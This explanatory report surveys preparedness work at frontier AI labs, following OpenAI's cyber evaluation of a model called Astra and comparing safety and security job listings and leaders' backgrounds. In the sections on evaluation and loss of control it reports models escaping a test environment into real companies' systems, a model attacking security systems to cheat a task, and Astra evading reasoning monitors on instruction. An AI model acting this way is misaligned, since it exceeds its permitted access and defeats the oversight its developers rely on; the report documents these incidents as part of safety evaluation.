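# Hiring for safety roles in frontier AI labs: the skills sought and whether security expertise transfers

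## What is preparedness work, and who does it inside an AI lab?

Preparedness work means measuring, forecasting and reducing severe risks from artificial intelligence (AI) models before they cause harm. Most people who do it work at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They build tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a well-defended computer network, and they design protections for the models that could. The name comes from OpenAI, which described its new Preparedness team in a 2023 job listing. The team reported directly to the chief technology officer, and its task was "identifying, tracking, and preparing for catastrophic risks".

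Each of these labs follows a safety framework, a published set of rules on which dangerous capabilities it tracks and which protections each capability level requires. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It covers three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up research into better AI. Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. A High model significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A Critical model creates a new kind of route to severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place while still developing it.

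A risk has to pass five tests before OpenAI tracks it this closely. There must be a plausible causal path to the harm and a way to measure the capability. The harm must be severe, either immediate or impossible to remedy, and "net new", meaning that nobody could have brought it about in the same way with the tools of 2021. That last condition matters a good deal for hiring because it selects for risks with little or no track record. Some areas fail one of the tests and go on a list for further research instead. The list includes a model's ability to underperform on purpose when tested, as well as nuclear weapons, which are there partly because so much of the relevant knowledge is classified.

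### One risk from start to finish

The risk of cyberattack is the easiest to follow through this system because OpenAI publicly took a model called Astra through every step in the summer of 2026.

Preparedness work starts with a threat model, a reasoned account of who or what could cause a harm, by which steps, and where someone could stop it. In OpenAI's account, a shortage of skilled labour limits how many serious attacks criminals and states can carry out, and a model that supplies the labour removes that limit. OpenAI's thresholds follow from this threat model. A model is High if, for example, it can automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if, without human help, it can find and exploit zero-days (flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about) in many hardened, real-world critical systems, or if it can plan and execute new kinds of attack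 on hardened targets from a single high-level instruction.

Capability evaluations come next, and they test whether a model can do the dangerous thing. For some time OpenAI relied on capture-the-flag exercises, in which the contestant proves a break-in by retrieving a hidden piece of text. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), GPT-5 scored 27% on one such exercise in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% three months later. OpenAI had retired these exercises by the time it published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, because scores were too close to the maximum to be informative.

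The replacements were harder but also had problems. Astra got full marks on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. OpenAI questioned the result because in one task Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used a different published flaw that it recalled from its training data. So the staff assembled 20 flaws that became public only after the model's training data ended. Astra still did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two zero-days.

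OpenAI's own security experts then had Astra attack a widely used browser and an operating system. They could supervise but not give hints. Astra broke out of the browser's protections after 29 hours. The experts found that this build lacked some of the public version's defences, so they had Astra attack the public version too, which took another 12 hours. Astra successfully attacked the operating system within 12 hours. Irregular, an outside security firm, found more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for the older model, and the successes included zero-days in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

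Whether that adds up to "many hardened real-world critical systems" is arguable, and the Framework leaves room for judgement. It treats any test result as a lower bound on what a model can do, since a determined attacker may get more out of it. Staff put the results into a report, and the Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders, determines whether the model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) concluded that Astra had reached that level.

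The Framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until the company has specified good enough safeguards. OpenAI halted development only in part. It paused the work on Astra that did not meet its new security controls and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, but continued smaller-scale training.

A safeguard is a measure that prevents, detects or limits harmful use or behaviour of a model. Astra needed two sets of safeguards, one of them against people who might use the model to attack others. For this set, OpenAI trained the model to refuse requests to help with attacks, added automatic detectors around it, and at first limited its most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of prompts designed to trick it into helping, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That leaves about one in twelve for the other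 safeguards to catch.

The other set addressed the possibility that the model itself would do something unauthorised. OpenAI built tests that tempted a model to cheat on a very hard hacking task by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. That's encouraging, though OpenAI later cautioned that passing such tests does not establish that a model is reliable elsewhere, partly because models can sometimes tell that they are being tested. Automated monitors also read Astra's reasoning and stop suspicious actions, but Astra could sometimes evade them when researchers instructed it to.

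The launch decision comes last. The people who do preparedness work supply most of the evidence, and the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership then approves or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the process. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after it first announced that it could not rule out the Critical level.

### Misuse, loss of control, and security

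The two sets of safeguards address the risk of misuse, in which people use a model to cause harm, and the risk of loss of control, in which a model causes harm by acting against its developers' intentions and is hard to correct.

Something close to the second happened in the summer of 2026. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a zero-day vulnerability and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic then searched the records of its own tests and found three cases in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. No malicious user was involved, and neither company intended the intrusions. They were real but mild by the definition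 above, since OpenAI, for one, could pause the relevant work once it knew.

The distinction between misuse and harm that comes from the model itself matters for hiring because the two risks require different arguments. To show that misuse is under control, a lab can argue that the model refuses harmful requests, that monitors will catch abusers in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. These arguments do little to address harm that comes from the model itself. For that risk, the lab has to argue that the model can't act on its own for long enough to do damage, that it reliably follows its instructions and values, or that people and other systems would notice and stop it.

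Safety and security are also formally separate jobs. Security protects the company's systems and model files from people, such as a foreign intelligence service that wants to steal a model. Safety prevents harm caused by the model or by people using it. In practice, the two increasingly overlap. OpenAI's *Technical Threat Investigator, Threat Intel Engineering*, a job listing from its Security department, describes a threat intelligence team that pursues both outsiders who attack OpenAI and people who use its models to attack others. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that after the Hugging Face incident, the company's security measures had to limit what its own models can reach, as well as keep intruders out. This required stronger isolation of the machines that run code written by models.

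### The teams that hire

OpenAI's job listings place the Preparedness team inside a larger group called Safety Systems. The listing for *Researcher, Frontier Risk Mitigations* divides the team's work into measurement (tracking and predicting what models can do), mitigation (keeping safeguards ahead of those capabilities) and coordination (maintaining the Preparedness Framework and getting other teams to meet its targets).

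According to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July 2026, and OpenAI denied this. Both agree that separate people lead the work on different risks. OpenAI says the leads for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Stan's *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (2026) reported in July that the safety teams as a whole now answer to Mia Glaese, a vice president of research and safety. For applicants, this means the work continues, though it may no longer be called Preparedness.

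Two other OpenAI departments hire for related work. Intelligence and Investigations looks for ongoing abuse. Its *Technical Abuse Investigator* searches usage data for signs of fraud, terrorism, child exploitation and other abuse, and shares on-call duty for emergencies. Security, as above, defends the company and hunts sophisticated attackers.

Anthropic divides the work differently. Its Frontier Red Team is a small research group that probes models for dangerous abilities and builds prototype defences (red teaming means attacking a system on its owner's behalf to find its weaknesses). Anthropic's 2026 job listing *Research Engineer / Scientist, Frontier Red Team (Cyber)* places the team in the company's Policy organisation. Techzine's March 2026 article *Anthropic launches institute for AI risks* reports that the team became part of the new Anthropic Institute under co-founder Jack Clark.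 Either way, it is separate from the product teams, and part of its job is to produce evidence for policymakers. Another team, Safeguards, builds and runs the protections against misuse of Anthropic's products. Alignment researchers study whether models behave as their developers intend, and Security protects the company and its model files.

Google DeepMind's counterpart to OpenAI's rulebook is its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets thresholds called critical capability levels. The company's nearest equivalent to a preparedness team has been the researchers who build dangerous-capability tests for that framework, alongside colleagues who work on AI safety and alignment more broadly.

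### Observed, measured and forecast risks

Only some of the risks in this field are speculative, so it helps to sort them by the kind of evidence for them. A risk is observed if models have already caused that kind of harm, at any scale. It is measured if tests show that a model has the dangerous capability but there is no public record of such harm. It is forecast if the case for it still rests on an argument about what future models will be able to do.

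Cyberattacks have already occurred, but the intrusions of 2026 fell far short of OpenAI's definition of severe harm, so the risk of a catastrophic attack is still a projection from smaller events.

AI labs test whether their models could help people make biological weapons. On a set of 322 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, Astra scored 56%, while 36 human virologists averaged 22%. Based on this and similar tests, OpenAI treats the model as High in biology, but only as a precaution. Astra fell short of the expert benchmark on another of the four tests. Answering questions about laboratory work is also different from doing it, and OpenAI acknowledges that further laboratory studies of how much models help people could change its conclusion.

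Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems with less and less human involvement, is a risk that has been forecast but not yet observed. The fear is that human oversight could not keep up. OpenAI sets the Critical level at the point where AI delivers a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running. In one test, Astra fixed 78% of a set of real bugs from OpenAI's own research that had taken experienced researchers hours or days, but OpenAI judged the model to be below even the High level. The company is already hiring to address the risk, both in Preparedness, with a *Researcher, Recursive Self-Improvement Safety*, and among its investigators, with an *Abuse Investigator (AI Self-Improvement Risk)*.

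Risks can move between these groups quickly. In December 2025 OpenAI was planning as though each new model might reach the High level in cybersecurity. In February 2026 it released the first model that it treated as High, and by July its models had broken into another company without a criminal directing them. OpenAI had warned in its threat model of April 2025, more than a year before there was an incident to learn from, that a model with strong cyber skills and enough autonomy might get past the barriers and monitors meant to contain it.

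The labs need to hire such people now for all three kinds of harm, and sometimes they want one person to cover all three. OpenAI's *Threat Modeler, Preparedness* job includes threat models for biological and cyber misuse, loss of control and self-improvement. The oldest source of people trained to think about attacks is the security profession, in companies, armed forces and intelligence agencies. Its members learned their skills against human opponents, with a long record of past attacks to study. The main question in deciding whom to hire is how well those skills still work when the record is short or missing, and when the opponent may be the model itself.

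## Which skills do the job advertisements ask for?

Frontier labs advertise safety jobs for three kinds of people. Some jobs suit machine-learning engineers who may know nothing about weapons or hacking, while others suit chemists, hackers and weapons engineers who may never have trained a model. A smaller number are for people who can turn one group's knowledge into work for the other. Job titles are a poor guide to the skills needed. OpenAI has advertised a biological and chemical risk job that asks for no biology or chemistry, and a cyber-risk job for which cybersecurity skills are optional. These requirements mostly make sense given the work the person will do.

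### Jobs where machine learning comes first

OpenAI's *Researcher, Frontier Cybersecurity Risks* builds safeguards to stop people from using OpenAI's models for serious cyberattacks. Applicants should have experience with deep learning and with transformers (the neural network design behind today's language models), know several ways of training large language models, and be good software engineers. They should also have significant experience building systems that prevent and detect abuse at scale. The advertisement lists background knowledge of cybersecurity last, as a "nice to have".

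That makes sense for a cyber job because many of the safeguards are themselves models. A typical detector is a classifier, a model that estimates how likely a conversation is to be an attempt at misuse. Engineers collect many examples of harmful and harmless requests, train the classifier on them, and measure how often it errs on examples it hasn't seen. The classifier then has to run on live conversations without slowing the product down. OpenAI expects the researcher to trade off delay against coverage, user privacy and the usefulness of the model.

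The training methods in the listing fit these tasks. Distillation trains a small, fast model to copy a large, slow one, which is one way to make a detector that needs little enough computing power to run everywhere. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on examples of good answers, including refusals. Policy optimisation rewards a model for good behaviour over many attempts, and can teach it to refuse a disguised attack while still helping a student with homework on the same subject. A professional hacker could tell the team which requests are dangerous but couldn't build these systems without first learning the methods. At OpenAI, colleagues in risk and threat modelling provide that knowledge of dangerous requests by working out what attackers are likely to try.

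OpenAI's *Researcher, Frontier Biological and Chemical Risks* is a more extreme case, because OpenAI did not list biology or chemistry among the skills. It wanted experience in machine-learning engineering or another relevant technical field, plus a "red-teaming mindset". The researcher is responsible for the scientific validity of capability evaluations. This means building sets of test questions, graders and scoring rules, and making sure that old tests stay current and still work. The mismatch probably arose partly because the listing began in January 2026 as OpenAI's *Researcher, Preparedness* (2026), a title that named no particular harm. The eligibility rules do reflect the subject's sensitivity. OpenAI accepted only US citizens, permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum, because the work may involve technical data under US export controls.

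OpenAI doesn't ask for a background in safety for some jobs either. One is *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations*, on a team that tries to stop AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) from doing serious unintended damage. The researcher searches through real incidents and turns them into training examples and repeatable tests. OpenAI wants strength in research engineering, machine-learning engineering or similar work, and tells applicants that they don't need prior experience in safety or alignment. It seems to expect a strong engineer to learn safety faster than a safety specialist would learn engineering.

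For the Frontier Risk Mitigations job, OpenAI asks for at least two years of experience in AI safety and four in research engineering. These requirements probably differ from those for the Agent Safety job because the mitigations researcher has to invent more. The Agent Safety team wants "strong executors", whereas the mitigations researcher sets research directions and develops new methods. Some of those methods come from interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and some from control, which aims to keep a model from doing damage even if it can't be trusted.

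Google DeepMind looks for similar skills. Its *Research Engineer, Frontier Safety Mitigations, DeepMind* (2026) requires five years of software development and experience bringing research into products in a frontier AI environment. The engineer builds classifiers, systems that combine signals from many separate conversations to spot a coordinated attack, and systems that act against repeat offenders' accounts. Experience in cybersecurity detection and response (watching a network for intruders and acting when one gets in) is preferred but not required.

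The same preference appears in an advertisement for a job that has nothing to do with human intruders. Google DeepMind's *Research Scientist, Frontier Safety Loss of Control, DeepMind* (2026) is for someone who will monitor the reasoning and behaviour of the company's AI agents and build ways to intervene when they do something harmful. Google DeepMind evidently considers experience of hunting intruders useful for this work but not essential. It does require experience in "frontier model risk", which few people outside the labs and the organisations that test their models can have.

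### Jobs where knowledge of the harm comes first

Anthropic nearly reverses these priorities for its cyber job on the Frontier Red Team. It lists "deep expertise in cybersecurity or security research" first, followed by research experience with AI agents and strong Python programming. Familiarity with AI safety research, exploit development and a record in hacking competitions are extras. The team sets AI attackers against AI defenders in simulated networks and builds tools that let models find and patch software flaws. It also tries models on real bug bounties, in which companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws, to compare them with human experts.

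Anthropic's *Policy Manager, Chemical Weapons and High Yield Explosives* (2026) asks for a PhD in chemistry, chemical engineering or a related field, and five to eight or more years of experience in defence against chemical weapons or explosives. Applicants should also know about dirty bombs, which use ordinary explosives to scatter radioactive material. The job is to write threat models, design tests of what Claude knows, review suspicious conversations and help engineers build detectors.

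Judging a chemistry answer takes a chemist because other people can't tell a fluent wrong answer from a correct one. The chemist has to decide whether the method would work, whether it leaves out the part most amateurs get wrong, and whether it adds anything to a standard textbook. If the chemist judges wrongly, the lab either holds back a harmless model or releases a dangerous one.

Writing the rules takes the same kind of knowledge. Anthropic's *Policy Design Manager, Conventional Weapons* (2026) explains that weapons components are often dual-use, meaning they also have civilian uses. Software that keeps a delivery drone on course, for example, resembles software that guides a weapon, so a rule against "weapons code" would either block ordinary engineers or miss most harmful uses. Anthropic requires an understanding of weapons law and applied expertise in weapons systems, gained for instance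 at a military research laboratory or an arms manufacturer. It prefers but does not require a working understanding of machine learning.

OpenAI's advertisement for a *Biosafety Red Teaming Specialist* asks for the most experience of any advertisement, at least eight years of technical work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. The specialist plans how testers should try to get dangerous biological help from a model, judges how serious the results are, and runs OpenAI's bio bounty programme, in which outside researchers take on set challenges and can win awards for what they find. Experience with AI safety evaluations is optional.

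Safety roles that deal with weapons don't always require weapons expertise. Anthropic's *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Radiological & Nuclear Harms* (2026) requires either a degree in physics or a nuclear subject or related work experience, plus experience in content moderation or policy enforcement on a large platform. Expertise in nuclear defence or non-proliferation is preferred but not required. The analyst reads real conversations and decides, often quickly, whether someone is doing harmless research or making a credible attempt at harm. Anthropic's *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Cyber Harm* (2026) does require experience in cybersecurity, including knowledge of attack techniques. It also requires experience in high-volume content review and the ability to analyse data with SQL or Python.

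The analysts need both kinds of experience because even an accurate classifier can flag mostly harmless conversations when misuse is rare. Suppose that one conversation in 100,000 is a real attempt to get help with a weapon, and that a classifier catches 99% of these while wrongly flagging one harmless conversation in 1,000. In ten million conversations, it catches 99 of the 100 real attempts but also flags about 10,000 harmless conversations, so only about one flag in a hundred is real. The classifier has high recall (it finds most of the real cases) but low precision (most of its flags are wrong). The analysts have to sort the flags, which takes practice with large volumes and enough physics or chemistry to recognise the real attempts. They also need to tell the engineers which harmless conversations keep setting off the classifier.

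The hardest cases involve users who are scientists. CBS News reported in *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* that Anthropic announced in September 2026 that it had blocked scientists whose use of Claude could support the development of biological weapons. A moderator without training in biology would struggle to tell such users from other working biologists.

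### Why two labs want opposite things for cyber risk

OpenAI's advertisement treats cybersecurity as a bonus and Anthropic's puts it first, but the jobs are different, so this doesn't show that the labs disagree about whether security people are right for this work. OpenAI's researcher builds safeguards, mostly by training models and running them reliably at scale. Anthropic's researcher studies attack and defence, and has to judge whether a model's attack is new and would work on a real target. OpenAI's testers needed the same judgement to see that Astra had passed one ExploitBench task by recalling a different flaw.

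Anthropic also advertises for a *Research Engineer* in cybersecurity reinforcement learning, a job that calls equally for experience in cybersecurity research and machine learning. The engineer designs practice environments in which Claude learns, by trial and reward, to write secure code and repair flaws. Anthropic suggests the right person might be an ethical hacker curious about language models, or a security engineer who wants to use AI to protect systems on a large scale.

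Unlike the other jobs, this one is on the team that leads Anthropic's reinforcement learning research, and its purpose is to make the models more capable at cyber defence. Defenders and attackers both need to be able to find flaws, so the work may well add to the risk that the Frontier Red Team measures and the Safeguards analysts police, even if it helps defenders more than attackers.

### Jobs that connect the two

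Even when a lab hires both engineers and weapons experts, the engineers can build an excellent detector for the wrong threat, and the weapons experts can describe a threat in terms that no engineer can turn into a test. A few jobs exist mainly to prevent these problems.

The clearest advertisement is OpenAI's for a Threat Modeler. OpenAI asks for a strong grasp of the AI alignment literature, knowledge of how AI evaluations work, and deep experience in threat modelling, risk analysis or adversarial thinking. It gives security, national security and safety as examples of fields where a candidate might have gained that experience.

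Each of these skills serves a stage of the job. The threat modeller first writes down how a harm could come about, then works with the evaluation staff to make sure their tests cover the steps a model would make easier. Once safeguards exist, the threat modeller and the heads of biology and cyber work out how much risk remains. Finally, the threat modeller explains to everyone else why an expensive safeguard is worth the money and when the company will need it.

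Of these listings, this one bears most directly on whether security expertise transfers, because OpenAI accepts a security background as a starting point but doesn't treat it as enough. Years of studying attackers should help a good deal with the threat models for cyber misuse, but less when the threat is the model itself, which is presumably why OpenAI also asks for knowledge of the alignment literature.

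OpenAI's *Model Policy Manager* makes the same kind of connection within a single field, turning knowledge of chemical and biological risks into a taxonomy of the kinds of request a model may receive and rules for how the model should handle them. Other teams use the taxonomy to prepare training data, write tests and monitor use. OpenAI asks for strong expertise in chemistry, biology or biosecurity and extensive experience of setting and enforcing policies for machine-learning models, a combination that must be rare.

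Google DeepMind's comparable job on the governance side is *Research Scientist, FSF Risk Modeling and Governance, DeepMind*. The person hired leads research for the company's Frontier Safety Framework. A summary on Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* lists the main duties as modelling a risk before any safeguards are in place, evaluating how well the safeguards work, and writing safety reports. The company's *Research Engineer, Frontier Safety Risk Assessment, DeepMind* job is closer to research and includes looking for new routes to harm through loss of control or the automation of AI research.

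Governments also need people who can develop threat models and mitigations for AI agents. The UK AI Security Institute's *Agentic AI Risk Modelling and Mitigations* team does this work with national security officials and gets access to models before release.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has advertised much of this as a single engineering job. xAI's *Member of Technical Staff, Safety (Security)* covers harm from misuse and from models that don't behave as intended. The work includes automated red teaming and protection against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model will read. xAI posted the job in July 2025, so its needs may have changed since.

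The job titles don't always make clear whether a role is in safety or security. OpenAI's *Frontier AI Risks Lead* is a job in safety intelligence, and OpenAI tells applicants that it is "not a cybersecurity, information security, or corporate security role". OpenAI's *Security Preparedness Lead, Coding Agents* (2026) has "security" in its title but belongs to Safety Systems, the same department as the Preparedness researchers.

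### The listings compared

The table lists fifteen of these jobs, with the machine-learning jobs first, then the jobs for domain experts, then those that need both. OpenAI's own job pages have no dates, so the dates for two of its jobs come from copies on an investor's job board. One of these, the copy of *Researcher, Frontier Cybersecurity Risks* (2026), is dated 19 February 2026.

| Lab | Role | Main skills | Optional skills | Degree or years | Date |
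|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Researcher, Frontier Cybersecurity Risks | Deep learning, training language models, safeguards against abuse at scale | Cybersecurity | None stated | February 2026 |
| OpenAI | Researcher, Frontier Biological and Chemical Risks | Machine-learning engineering or another relevant technical field, "red-teaming mindset" | Hands-on red teaming, social effects of AI | None stated | January 2026 |
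| OpenAI | Researcher, Agent Safety | Research or machine-learning engineering, or similar | None stated | None stated | Undated |
| OpenAI | Researcher, Frontier Risk Mitigations | AI safety research, research engineering, Python | None stated | PhD or other degree; 2+ years in AI safety, 4+ in research engineering | Undated |
| Google DeepMind | Research Engineer, Frontier Safety Mitigations | Software development, frontier AI experience | Cyber detection and response, classifiers, AI control | Bachelor's or equivalent; 5 years in software | April 2026 |
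| Google DeepMind | Research Scientist, Loss of Control | Python, frontier AI research, frontier model risk | Cyber detection and response, AI control | Bachelor's or equivalent; 2 years in engineering | June 2026 |
| Anthropic | Frontier Red Team (Cyber) | Cybersecurity, research with AI agents, Python | Exploit development, hacking competitions, AI safety | Bachelor's or equivalent | 2026 |
| Anthropic | Policy Manager, Chemical Weapons and High Yield Explosives | Chemistry, weapons or explosives defence | Work for arms-control, defence or intelligence bodies | PhD and 5–8+ years; formal minimum is a bachelor's or equivalent | April 2026 |
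| Anthropic | Policy Design Manager, Conventional Weapons | Weapons systems, weapons law, policy writing | Machine learning, export controls | Bachelor's or equivalent | September 2026 |
| OpenAI | Biosafety Red Teaming Specialist | CBRN expertise, adversarial thinking, programme management | AI safety evaluations, running a bounty programme | 8+ years | Undated |
| Anthropic | Enforcement Analyst, Radiological & Nuclear | Physics or nuclear background, content moderation or policy enforcement | Nuclear defence or non-proliferation, SQL | Bachelor's or equivalent | July 2026 |
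| Anthropic | Enforcement Analyst, Cyber Harm | Cybersecurity, high-volume content review, SQL or Python | Threat intelligence, work with government | Bachelor's or equivalent | July 2026 |
| Anthropic | Research Engineer, Cybersecurity RL | Cybersecurity research, machine learning, software engineering | Detection and response, reinforcement learning | Bachelor's or equivalent | Undated |
| OpenAI | Threat Modeler | Alignment literature, threat modelling or risk analysis, AI evaluations | None stated | None stated | Undated |
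| OpenAI | Model Policy Manager | Chemistry, biology or biosecurity; policies for machine-learning models | None stated | None stated | Undated |

Cybersecurity is a main requirement in three of the fifteen advertisements in the table, all at Anthropic. It is one of several acceptable backgrounds for OpenAI's Threat Modeler and a plus in three more jobs. These proportions are weak evidence about the labs' hiring as a whole, because the jobs in the table were chosen to show the range. But they suggest that a security professional who applies to every job with "cyber" or "risk" in the title will waste many applications.

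Labs generally ask for more years of experience in older fields. OpenAI asks for eight years for work on biological and other CBRN threats, which people have studied for decades. Google DeepMind asks for two years of engineering experience for work on loss of control, and OpenAI's Agent Safety team doesn't specify any. Hardly anyone could have eight years of experience with autonomous AI agents, so the labs have to select for general ability instead.

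The labs also tend to ask for comfort with ambiguity in areas where there's no long record to learn from. Almost every employer asks for that, so the phrase is weak evidence on its own. Anthropic is more specific in its listing for a conventional weapons job, where it asks for people who are drawn to problems with "no established playbook". In several listings, the labs also ask for the ability to explain technical findings to non-specialists, which makes sense when the people who decide whether to release a model are not experts in every harm.

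### The argument over hiring weapons experts

The weapons jobs attracted public attention in March 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic hires explosives expert to prevent misuse* (2026), drawing on a BBC report, described a chemical weapons job at Anthropic and a similar one at OpenAI.

Stephanie Hare, a technology researcher who co-presents a BBC programme on AI, raised the strongest objection. Sim's *Anthropic Seeks Weapons Expert Amid Growing AI Safety Concerns* reports that she asked whether it is ever safe to let AI systems handle sensitive information about explosives, chemicals and radiological weapons. She added that no treaty or regulation covers this work and that "all of this is happening out of sight". The Jerusalem Post reported a related worry that trying to make a model withhold weapons information may expose it to more of that information.

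Anthropic replied that the post was in line with other roles it had created for sensitive fields, which did not show that the practice was safe. The company gave a fuller answer in July, when Axios' *Help wanted* counted 32 openings there for people to prevent misuse, on subjects from nuclear weapons to financial scams. A spokesperson told Axios that Anthropic regularly hires experts in these harms to test its systems before it releases a model, and that it names the exact harm in the job title to find the right candidates.

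Whether Hare's first concern is justified depends on how the lab uses the expert's knowledge. Asking a model dangerous questions and grading its answers doesn't teach the model anything, as long as the lab keeps the questions and grades out of later training. Training is riskier, and some of the experts' work feeds into it. For example, OpenAI's Model Policy Manager produces taxonomies that inform training data. But a model can learn to refuse from examples of dangerous questions followed by refusals, without seeing the correct answers, and a detector can be a separate model that users never talk to. For the conventional weapons job, Anthropic also requires the ability to analyse weapons from open sources alone, which should limit how much secret knowledge the new employee brings.

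A careful lab can probably keep this risk small. If it refused to hire experts, it would know less about what its models can already do. The written threat models and answer keys are still a hazard because a thief could use them without any AI, and the lab's security staff should be responsible for protecting them.

Her second concern is harder to answer because outsiders can't check how careful a lab is. The Next Web's *Anthropic's job ads read like a threat assessment* (2026) made a similar criticism in July, noting that the companies that build the most dangerous capabilities also decide how to contain them, that the United States had no comprehensive AI safety law, and that fewer than one in a hundred new AI PhDs go into government. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has ranked AI companies as the next tier of risk after hostile states. Hiring good experts doesn't remove this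 problem, and may make it slightly worse if they would otherwise have worked for a regulator.

Some of the coverage was misleading. Most of the weapons posts don't involve coding, as The Next Web reported, but the cyber analyst needs SQL or Python. Sim reported that the chemical weapons job required a PhD. The listing asks for one, but its small print sets the minimum at a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience. Anthropic uses the same line in its other listings, so it is probably standard text, but an applicant with twenty years in bomb disposal and no doctorate would still have reason to apply.

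### How far to trust a listing

Job listings describe what labs would like in a candidate, which may be more than they require. Anthropic tells applicants that not all strong candidates will meet every qualification and encourages them to apply anyway. OpenAI introduces its list with "You might thrive in this role if you", which doesn't make the items strict requirements. Google DeepMind's listings and some of Anthropic's newer ones separate minimum from preferred qualifications, so they are a better guide to what is required. Even in those listings, a hiring manager may care far more about one qualification than the rest.

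Journalists and politicians also read job listings. A title such as "Radiological & Nuclear Harms" helps a specialist find the job and signals to these other readers that the company takes the danger seriously.

The main limitation of job listings is that they don't show who got the job, or whether anyone did. Semafor reported in a March headline that Anthropic was hiring an explosives expert, but a copy of the listing has a posting date of 28 April, six weeks later. Labs can also fill posts without advertising, through personal contacts or by moving their own staff.

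## Who has led preparedness work, and what were their backgrounds?

OpenAI's Head of Preparedness role is the best case for comparing a job listing with the people hired, because more of its history is public than that of any similar post. Four people have held or shared the role since 2023. All came from machine learning or the technology industry, and as far as their published careers show, none had spent long in cybersecurity, the armed forces or intelligence.

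### A professor, then two executives

OpenAI set up the Preparedness team in October 2023. According to Infobae's *OpenAI elimina el equipo dedicado a analizar los riesgos* (2026), the risks the team studied included persuasion, cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and models that could copy themselves and adapt without human help. The team's first head was Aleksander Madry, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where he ran a centre for deployable machine learning.

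Madry, OpenAI's first choice to lead preparedness, was an academic whose best-known research was on adversarial examples. These are inputs that someone has altered slightly to fool a model, such as a photograph with changes too small for a person to notice. He and his students developed a way of training models to resist them. He had no career in security, but he had spent years studying how an opponent could make a system fail.

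OpenAI moved Madry in July 2024 to a job on AI reasoning that included related safety work, according to Rogelberg (2025), in *OpenAI is hiring a 'head of preparedness' with a $550,000 salary*. The preparedness role then went jointly to Lilian Weng, a machine-learning researcher who already ran OpenAI's Safety Systems department, and Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, who had led work on responsible AI at Facebook. Weng left the company within months. Mashable's *OpenAI looks to hire a new Head of Preparedness* reports that the arrangement ended in July 2025, when Quiñonero Candela moved to a different team. He had probably stopped leading the work before then, since Obsolete's *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* reported his exit from the role that spring.

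By that time, Sandhini Agarwal was making many of the decisions. An OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete that she had led the Safety Advisory Group for two months and was "functionally heading up all of the governance work", including deciding which mitigations were necessary. A former employee complained that safety procedures were so siloed that they could never tell what OpenAI had promised or whether anyone had done it. One anonymous complaint is weak evidence, but people outside the company also had little way of knowing who was in charge.

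OpenAI's preparedness work continued without a permanent head. The company published the second version of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 and kept testing and releasing models under it. By the end of that year, it evidently thought it needed a single leader again.

### What OpenAI asked for in December 2025

OpenAI advertised for a Head of Preparedness in December 2025, with a base salary of $555,000 plus equity. According to the listing, one person would be responsible for the capability evaluations, threat models and mitigations, and for making them work together. The head would lead a small team, keep the evaluations reliable as products changed quickly, check that the safeguards for cyber and biological risks matched the threat models, and revise the Preparedness Framework when new risks appeared. Much of the job would be persuading research, engineering, product, enforcement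 and governance teams, which the head would not manage, to use the results.

OpenAI asked for deep technical expertise in "machine learning, AI safety, evaluations, security, or adjacent risk domains", so a security expert could apply without being an expert in machine learning, and vice versa. It also listed threat modelling, cybersecurity, biosecurity and misalignment or deception as nice to have. A security background could therefore count towards both the required expertise and the nice-to-haves, but applicants didn't need one. This makes sense for a job that covers several risks, since hardly anyone is an expert in all of them.

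OpenAI also wanted someone who had designed or run rigorous evaluations of complex technical systems, had led technical teams or projects across several departments, and was comfortable making high-stakes technical decisions under uncertainty. It didn't ask for a degree or a minimum number of years of experience.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the job in more detail in a post on X, which Rogelberg quotes. The head would help give defenders advanced cyber abilities while keeping those abilities from attackers, do something similar for biology, and work out how to be confident in the safety of systems that can improve themselves. Altman thought that OpenAI was already good at measuring growing capabilities and now needed a more nuanced understanding of how people could abuse them. Security professionals do similar work, at least on misuse. From this description, a threat analyst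 with some knowledge of machine learning would have been a plausible choice.

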